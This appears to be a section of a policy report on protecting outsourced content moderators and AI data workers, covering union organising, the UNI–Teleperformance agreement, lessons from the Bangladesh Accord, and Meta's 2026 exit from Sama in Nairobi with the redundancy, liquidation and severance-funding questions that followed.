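Some moderators say they lost their jobs for trying to organise. UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions* (2025) accuses Telus, the Canadian contractor, of firing union activists who moderated TikTok in Turkey. A worker there, under the pseudonym Özlem, said that colleagues lost their jobs when staff demanded better conditions. *The People Behind the Screens* notes that Telus Digital's annual report lists unionisation as a business risk, but companies list many kinds of risk for investors, so this does not show why Telus dismissed anyone. Neither publication includes a reply from Telus.

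Telus suspended a moderator in Germany after he spoke to the Bundestag in 2023. His union went to court, and he got his job back about four months later. Daniel Motaung is still waiting for a trial in Nairobi. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying, not for trying to start a union. The cases differ in more than union support, since the German moderator's employer was local and its right to dismiss him was the only issue. Still, an established union with its own lawyers allowed him to act quickly.

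Contractors and clients can also discourage organising by warning that the contract could move to another country. UNI reports several cases in which workers who raised concerns were told this. Unfair dismissal laws offer little protection against such a move, because a client can end a contract without dismissing any particular union member.

### The June 2026 ruling on outsourced workers

A lawsuit may have given outsourced workers in Kenya a way to benefit from agreements that other workers' unions have negotiated. The Kenya Plantation and Agricultural Workers Union sued the sisal producer Rea Vipingo and an outsourcing firm, Essential Business Advisory Services, to enforce a collective agreement from May 2024. It also alleged that the companies had made unlawful deductions from wages and victimised people who joined the union.

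The outsourcing firm answered that it was not a party to the agreement. The court closed the case as premature in July 2025 but reopened it in January 2026 to hear the arguments in full (*Kenya Plantation & Agricultural Workers Union v Rea Vipingo Limited & another*, Employment and Labour Relations Court, 2026).

On 11 June 2026 the court ruled that outsourced workers may join a union of their choice and benefit from the collective agreement where they work, according to Francis Atwoli, who heads Kenya's union federation, COTU (Omelo and Nyarianya, 2026, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). Casual and piece-rate workers would gain the same rights, and non-members could pay the union a fee for the benefits. Atwoli also said some outsourced staff earn half as much as permanent colleagues in the same job (Eastleigh Voice, *COTU backs High Court decision allowing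 outsourced workers to unionise*). Press reports mention no appeal by either company.

COTU has an interest in reading the judgment broadly, and it still wants Parliament to add outsourced labour to the Labour Relations Act. In another case, a judge held that non-union staff cannot claim discrimination merely because a collective agreement gives others better terms, according to The Standard's *Court declines to award 64 KPA employees 20pc pay hike*. An outsourced worker would therefore be safer joining the union or paying its fee than relying on a general right to equal treatment.

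Moderators would gain less from the ruling than plantation workers would. Rea Vipingo's outsourced staff work alongside people already covered by a collective agreement. Grace worked on Meta's software in Sama's office, and no collective agreement covered Meta staff in Kenya, so she had no agreement to share. If a contractor such as Teleperformance signed one with COWU, agency workers in its offices could benefit.

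### UNI's agreement with Teleperformance

Teleperformance has gone further than other large moderation contractors in accepting unions. In July 2021, the French National Contact Point's *Teleperformance in France and the World* (2021) reported that mediation over UNI Global Union's complaint about working conditions had failed to produce an agreement. On 1 December 2022, Teleperformance and UNI signed an agreement in Paris covering 440,000 employees in 88 countries, including content moderators (UNI Global Union, 2022).

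The agreement does not set wages. It commits Teleperformance to respect the right to organise and bargain, to let union representatives into its workplaces, and to disclose how and when it monitors staff. Nearshore Americas' *Breakdown* sets out how a complaint proceeds:

1. A recognised union takes it to local management. Where there is none, UNI does.
2. If local management cannot resolve it, the country manager tries.
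3. UNI then raises it with a person Teleperformance has appointed, who contacts the manager responsible.
4. Two representatives from each side discuss it at a review meeting.
5. If they fail, the parties can bring in a neutral mediator and finally an arbitrator, whose decision binds them.

This procedure does not cover disputes connected with collective bargaining agreements. A union could use the procedure if a manager barred organisers from an office in Nairobi, but not to obtain a raise that Teleperformance had refused in negotiations.

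In return, UNI agreed to warn the company before publishing damaging information about labour issues, allow reasonable time to settle before suing, and promptly remove negative news from its website. These terms bind UNI but not necessarily its member unions, and they do not bind the workers. They still limit UNI's use of publicity, which had helped persuade Teleperformance to negotiate. An investigation of TikTok moderation in Colombia by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) and TIME had prompted a government inquiry weeks before the signing. The labour ministry later found no evidence of the health and safety problems that journalists had reported, according to a document obtained by Nearshore Americas.

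Putting the agreement into practice takes a further deal in each country:

| Country | Result |
|---|---|
| Colombia | An April 2023 deal guaranteed 40,000 workers the right to form a union; moderators later won a collective agreement |
| El Salvador, Jamaica, Poland, Romania | Deals in the first year gave unions access to staff in offices and at home |
| Kenya | In April 2025 the company recognised COWU and promised access and neutrality |
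| Ireland | In April 2025 remote workers gained union recognition, which Irish law does not require of employers |
| Portugal | In 2025 moderators were organising and putting the agreement into practice |

Colombia has the most substantial result. TBIJ's *Teleperformance signs 'historic agreement' allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023) reports that the first deal also gave organisers access to workplaces and a channel to management, which made the later collective agreement easier to reach. The Kenyan deal is at an earlier stage. UNI Global Union's *Implementation agreement with Teleperformance in Kenya sets path for organizing* (2025) mentions a joint committee to monitor it, but no terms on pay or exposure to violent material. In Ireland, CWU's *Global agreement in action* (2025) describes a route to collective bargaining rather than a finished contract.

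A year after the signing, UNI Global Union said there were over 50,000 workers in the first five countries, or about 11 per cent of those the global agreement covers. The agreement had an original term of three years, so it ended in December 2025 unless the parties extended it.

Even a renewed agreement would bind only the contractor. Özlem said that managers at Telus told workers who complained that TikTok, the client, required these conditions. A union can win longer breaks from Teleperformance, but it also needs a promise from the client not to penalise the contractor for the slower pace.

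### How the Bangladesh Accord bound the buyers

The main model for such a promise is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Clothing brands signed it with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse in April 2013. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

The Accord worked in six steps:

1. Brands disclosed which Bangladeshi factories supplied them, and the Accord published a combined list.
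2. Engineers independent of both the brands and the factory owners inspected each building for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and the Accord published their reports.
3. Each factory received a repair plan with deadlines, and the engineers returned to check the work.
4. Brands paid for the programme according to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. They also had to negotiate commercial terms that made the repairs affordable for factories.
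5. If a factory refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it.
6. A union could bring a complaint against a brand before a committee of brand and union representatives, with a neutral chair from the ILO. The losing side could take the dispute to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

The price commitment was the weakest because it set no price. A brand could meet it by paying higher prices, lending money or promising future orders, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the help was enough. Even so, the Accord placed a duty on the buyer that AI companies' supplier codes omit.

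In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had neither made suppliers carry out repairs on time nor helped to pay for them. Both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names stayed secret under the settlements.

A similar arbitration clause would spare moderators much of the argument over jurisdiction that arose in the Kenyan lawsuits, because Meta would accept the arbitrators' authority in advance by signing. The United States and Kenya both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty that requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions.

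### Repairs and safety committees

The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. By its own count, factories had fixed around 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections by the time the original agreement ended in 2018, and more than 90 per cent by 2020, when a Bangladeshi body took over. Most factories had missed their original deadlines. The figures are good evidence of physical repairs because engineers went back to check. They do not show how many repairs the factories would have made anyway, since the government and other buyers were also demanding changes after the disaster.

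In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) tested part of the approach with a control group. She worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival scheme that North American retailers had set up without unions as equal partners. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many existed only on paper. Boudreau randomly chose which of 84 factories would have the Alliance enforce this rule more intensively.

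Factories that faced stricter enforcement complied better with the law, and their committees were more active. Physical safety and workers' awareness of it improved slightly, with no detectable loss of productivity. Most of the gains came from well-managed factories. In badly managed ones, conditions did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

These results support the moderators' demand for safety committees, but only if pressure from buyers backs the committees. They also suggest that a committee would achieve little at a contractor where supervisors bully staff, as workers told Fairwork happened at Sama. The trial did not test union involvement or arbitration.

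### Would the same model work for data work?

GIZ notes that AI supply chains have no equivalent of the Accord's public supplier lists, independent checks or enforceable promises from buyers. Nothing prevents AI companies from signing an agreement with all three. Whether it would work as well depends on how far data work shares the conditions that helped the Accord.

The small number of AI buyers favours an agreement. The Bangladesh Accord needed more than 200 signatures to cover about 1,600 factories, whereas Silva found five technology companies using at least 30 data work suppliers. A contractor that earns nearly half its revenue from one client would find it hard to ignore a rule that client had agreed to. But with so few buyers, a single refusal would also leave a large gap in coverage. Walmart and Gap declined to join the Accord, citing legal liability, and helped found the Alliance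 instead. Most large AI clients are also American and may share this concern.

Inspectors would have a harder job than in clothing factories, where an engineer can visit and test whether the columns will hold. Moderators may work at home, and their injuries develop over months. If they use a client's software, however, its records could show every hour they spend on violent material, which is better evidence than a single visit. Inspectors could check those hours against the alliance's limit of one hour a day. An agreement would need to require the client to open its records to inspectors.

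Data work has had no disaster comparable to the Rana Plaza factory collapse, which killed more than 1,100 people and put pressure on clothing brands to sign the Accord. Unions had drafted a similar agreement before the collapse, but only PVH and Tchibo had signed it. The Nairobi moderators' psychiatric diagnoses did not put the same pressure on Meta.

But buyers have also signed binding agreements without a mass disaster to prompt them. In 2019, Levi Strauss and two other American clothing companies signed agreements in Lesotho after investigators found that managers at a supplier had coerced women workers into sex. The companies promised to reduce their orders if the supplier failed to act on harassment, and an independent body investigated complaints. Lesotho is a closer model for content moderation than Bangladesh because it involved three buyers, one supplier and a kind of harm that engineers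 could not detect.

The biggest difference is how easily clients can move. Clothing brands depended on Bangladesh's thousands of factories and trained workers, which no other country could quickly replace at the same price. The Accord's signatories also promised to keep buying there for its first two years. Meta, by contrast, moved its African moderation from Sama to Majorel within months. An agreement limited to Kenya would give a client a reason to leave, even if the difficulty of finding workers with the right languages slowed the move. An agreement covering all of the client's contractors, in every country, would remove that reason, because the same labour standards would apply in Accra as in Nairobi.

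## What is owed to workers when a client ends the contract

Even a client with good labour standards will sometimes stop buying from a contractor, because the client's plans change, a rival contractor is cheaper or the contractor breaks the rules. When Meta ended a major contract with Sama in 2026, 1,108 people in Nairobi faced redundancy, and within seven months Sama was in liquidation. Kenyan law gave those workers claims against Sama, but they had claims against Meta only if they could show that it was also their employer or had injured them.

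### Responsible exit

Responsible exit means ending a contract in a way that limits the harm to the people who did the work. It has five parts:

- **notice** long enough for the contractor to look for other work and for staff to look for other jobs;
- **consultation** with the contractor and workers' representatives before the decision is final;
- **severance** for people who lose their jobs;
- **continued care** for illnesses the work caused, after employment ends;
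- **payment of what is due**, including wages, bonuses, unused leave and the client's own unpaid bills.

What a client owes workers is a separate matter from whether it has a good reason to leave. A client may be right to drop a contractor that underpays its staff, and EU due diligence rules may eventually require it to suspend the work. But a sudden exit also hurts the underpaid staff. If the tasks are dangerous, the client can immediately stop sending them and still pay for the notice period.

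### From the Swedish report to the liquidation

In late February 2026, the newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Kenya were reviewing intimate recordings from Meta's camera glasses (Fortune, 2026). The journalists had interviewed more than thirty Sama employees, who all spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments*. The workers, who labelled the footage for Meta's AI, described clips of people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex.

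Grace, the night-shift worker, says the work paused on the night of publication, when Meta emptied the queues. Less than two months later Meta ended the contract, according to a BBC report summarised in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama announced the redundancies on 16 April. It said it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, and that most of the affected staff worked on the cancelled programme (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

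On 9 November Perrigo reported, based on a letter to Sama's creditors, that the company was liquidating its assets and had cited lawsuits. Lawsuits can ruin a company before it loses any of them, through legal fees and by deterring clients and lenders, but neither of the older moderators' cases had reached trial, and Sama had just lost Meta, a client it had relied on for years. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, traces that relationship to 2017, when about 1,500 Sama staff labelled data for Meta. When Sama gave up content moderation in 2023, it cut about 200 jobs, less than a fifth of the number it cut in April 2026. The loss of Meta's business probably contributed at least as much to the liquidation as the lawsuits did.

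### Why Meta left

Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. In a statement to the BBC, quoted by NDTV, Sama replied that it had consistently met them and had "at no point" been notified of a failure. In April its country head, Annepeace Alwala, had given a more general explanation, that client programmes in the industry "evolve".

Workers blame the Swedish report for Meta's cancellation of the contract. Grace told Arends that Sama gave its staff this reason. Naftali Wambalo, who co-founded the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accuses Meta of retaliating against people who spoke out. Meta had not responded to that accusation when The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* appeared. HapaKenya (2026) offers mounting legal and regulatory pressure as another explanation.

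The timing fits the workers' account best, since Meta had kept Sama as a labelling contractor through four years of litigation and ended the contract within weeks of the report. But Meta's explanation could also be true. If Sama failed a confidentiality standard, Meta may have regarded the interviews as the breach. Meta could settle much of the argument by naming the standard and showing when it raised the problem with Sama. Clients' codes usually provide for a correction plan before termination, and Sama's statement implies that it never received one.

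Whatever Meta intended, workers elsewhere can see that about thirty people spoke to journalists and more than a thousand lost their jobs. Replacing Sama also doesn't solve the problem the journalists uncovered. The footage came from Meta's glasses through Meta's software, so another contractor's staff would see the same material unless Meta filtered it first.

### What Kenyan law required

Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act sets out what an employer must do before making staff redundant. These duties applied to Sama because it was the employer.

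| Part of exit | What the law required of Sama | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Notice of the planned redundancies to the labour office and to workers or their union, then a month's notice or a month's pay for each person dismissed | Sama issued notices on 16 April, and the cuts were to take effect that month |
| Consultation | Discussion of alternatives, which courts have read into the Act | Sama asked Meta to keep the work |
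| Severance | At least 15 days' pay for each completed year, plus unused leave | Sama said it was following section 40 |
| Continued care | Nothing specific after the job ends | Sama offered counselling at its office |

Sama appears to have given too little notice. Kenyan courts have generally required a month between the first notice and the dismissals, and an employer can't replace that month with pay. Nzomo reported in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* (2026) that the cuts would take effect later in April, and one of the workers now suing lost his job on 30 April. Unless Sama had given an earlier notice, he had only two weeks. A court could find his redundancy unfair for that reason alone, even though Sama plainly had less work to offer.

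*Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) describes a case in which a court ordered Nokia's Kenyan network company to pay one former employee KSh 9.8 million, about $76,000, for unfair redundancy. Sama had a stronger reason than a general restructuring because a client had withdrawn the work. But it would still have to follow a fair procedure and explain how it chose which staff outside Meta's programme to lay off.

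Legal severance is modest for people on Sama's wages. Grace had worked there for more than a decade and earned KSh 30,000 a month, so ten completed years would entitle her to about KSh 150,000 ($1,160). Someone on a series of short contracts may get much less, because a contractor that lets the last contract expire can argue that there was no redundancy and that each contract was too short to include a completed year.

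Alwala said affected staff had access to living wages, full benefits, medical cover and counselling from licensed practitioners, according to TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026). Most of these come with the job, and in-office counselling is of little use to someone who no longer works there.

### Where workers rank among creditors

A liquidator sells a company's assets and divides the money among its creditors. The workers' priority among them depends partly on which Sama company is in liquidation. Sama's American parent and its Kenyan subsidiary are legally separate, and Motaung and the dismissed moderators sued the subsidiary. If the parent runs out of money, the workers still have their claims against the subsidiary, but it may be unable to pay once the parent stops supporting it.

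In a Kenyan liquidation, the Insolvency Act of 2015 sets the order:

| Order of payment | Debts | What a Sama worker might claim |
|---|---|---|
| From the pledged asset | Loans secured on a particular asset, such as a building | Nothing |
| First | The costs of the liquidation | Nothing |
| Second | Employees' claims, up to KSh 200,000 each | Wages from the last four months, holiday pay and redundancy compensation |
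| Third | Certain taxes | Nothing |
| Last | Ordinary unsecured debts | Anything above the limit, and damages for illness or unfair dismissal |

If Sama had not already paid Grace's severance, it would fall within the limit. A moderator with PTSD would be much worse off, because compensation for the illness is an ordinary debt. If KSh 50 million remained for ordinary creditors who were owed KSh 500 million, each would receive a tenth of what they were owed, so a moderator awarded KSh 1 million would receive KSh 100,000.

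Workers also have to submit their claims and have them accepted. Launch Base Africa's *Sunset for the Blue Flame* (2026) reports that creditors of Koko Networks, a Nairobi cooking-fuel company, met online in April 2026 to consider the administrators' proposals and have their claims checked. The company was in administration, a procedure that can lead to rescue or liquidation. Unpaid wages are fairly easy to prove with a payslip, but the value of a psychiatric injury that no court has examined is much harder to establish. Former moderators who have returned to other countries may also not hear of the deadline for claims.

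People who lose their jobs because of the insolvency itself have different rights from those made redundant in April, because Section 40 does not apply to them. Another part of the Employment Act lets them ask the government to pay some of what the employer owes, within limits, but not damages for trauma.

### Pending lawsuits and the client's liability

If a Kenyan court orders a liquidation, anyone suing the company needs the court's permission to continue. In a voluntary liquidation, lawsuits can continue unless the court stops them. Either way, the moderators may spend money winning a judgment that the company can't pay.

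Sama's liquidation does not automatically stop the claims against Meta, which are now far more important because Meta may be the only defendant able to pay for years of treatment. The Oversight Lab, which is campaigning for compensation, argues that the present system leaves workers "chasing a contractor", in Ngugi's words. More than 100 former workers were seeking accountability for their working conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

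The liquidation could still weaken the case against Meta. Sama's managers will disperse, and its contracts, attendance records and emails may be lost when the office closes. Meta could also blame Sama for the harm when Sama is no longer there to respond. The moderators' lawyers would benefit from asking the court to order the liquidator to preserve the records, particularly the outsourcing contract that none of the companies produced in 2023.

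### The dilemma of staying or leaving

A client that learns of abuse at a contractor seems to have only bad choices. It can keep paying for work done in abusive conditions, or it can end the contract, in which case the workers lose their wages and perhaps a defendant that could have compensated them.

Vota describes a trial that indicates how much such jobs can raise workers' earnings. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomly assigned 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training to one of three groups: training with a referral to a job at Sama, training alone, or a comparison group. Those who received both the training and the referral later earned 37 per cent more than the comparison group. Those who received only the training earned no more after two and a half years, so the gain came from access to the job.

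People who had worked at Sama and left also earned more, which suggests that the experience was useful to other employers. But the comparison was not randomized, and abler workers may have found it easier to move on. Those workers also left one at a time, while Sama was hiring, whereas in April 2026 more than a thousand people with similar skills began looking for work at once. The Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation had promoted this kind of outsourcing as a route out of poverty, and Vota faults them for never pricing the risk that a client would leave.

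Those who favour leaving reply that a client has no real power to enforce its supplier code if its contractors know it will tolerate any abuse to save the jobs. There are also abuses, such as forced labour, that no wage can justify.

The dilemma is less severe if future purchases and past harm are treated as separate decisions. Meta could stop buying from Sama and still pay for the treatment of people who fell ill doing its work. It could also require the next contractor in Nairobi to offer jobs to Sama's staff. In 2023, however, the moderators alleged that Majorel, the new contractor, had agreed not to hire anyone from Sama. A rehiring requirement would not help if the work left the country, as Meta's moderation did when it moved to Ghana, but paying for treatment still would.

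### Paying for an exit in advance

An assumed case gives the size of the bill. Suppose all 1,108 workers earned Sama's salary floor of KSh 30,805 and had completed two years, close to the average of 25 months that Vota reports for 2020. Each would be due a month's pay for notice and about another month's pay in severance:

1,108 × KSh 30,805 × 2 ≈ KSh 68 million, or about $530,000

That would be a heavy expense for a contractor that has just lost its main client, but a trivial one for Meta.

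The client could pay into a severance fund for each month of work. At Sama's salary floor, fifteen days' pay per year of service comes to about KSh 1,280 ($10) per worker each month. The money must be held in a trust that the contractor can't draw on, or a liquidator might divide it among all the creditors. Such a fund would have covered the April severance regardless of Sama's finances. It would not cover the costs of trauma unless the contributions were much larger. A new fund would also hold too little if the client left in the first few months, though a fund shared by many clients could cover the shortfall.

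Under a payment bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay the workers if the contractor does not. American law has long required such bonds on large federal building projects to protect workers and suppliers. If an insurer charged an annual 2 per cent, a bond for the whole KSh 68 million would cost about $10,600 a year. But insurers might charge a contractor facing several lawsuits far more, or refuse to issue a bond, so the client would need to require one when it first signs the contract.

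**Client guarantees.** Meta could have promised to pay whatever Sama's workers were owed if Sama failed. Clothing companies have sometimes covered such debts after a supplier defaulted. In 2022 Victoria's Secret financed $8.3 million in severance for about 1,250 Thai workers whose factory had closed the year before without paying them, but only after a long campaign. A guarantee signed at the start would not depend on publicity, provided the contract let workers enforce it themselves. It could also cover court awards for psychological injury, which a fund or bond of this size could not.

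A contractor that knows the client has guaranteed to cover unpaid wages has less reason to set money aside for them. The client can limit this risk by holding back part of each payment until the contractor proves it has paid its staff.

Kenya already requires employers to insure against work injuries, but a moderator would have to show that a mental illness counts as one. A separate liability policy could cover trauma more clearly. But many such policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, and PTSD can appear or worsen after the job ends. A policy that lapsed when the contractor closed would therefore exclude some workers, so the client would have to buy cover that continues for several years after its exit. An insurer would also refuse to cover claims already under way, so a policy bought in 2026 would not cover Motaung's.

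A joint liability law could let workers collect unpaid wages from the client as well as the contractor. California already has such a rule for many companies that use labour contractors, but it applies only to work at the client's premises or worksite, so it would not cover an office that Sama ran in Nairobi. Kenya could adopt a broader version. Workers would then have to prove only that they had done Meta's work and had not been paid for it, not who controlled their pace or whether Meta was their employer. They might still have to enforce the award in California.

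Joint liability would also give a client good reason to check a contractor's accounts before signing, and to ask whether a very low bid leaves enough to pay the staff, because the client might have to pay the wages itself.
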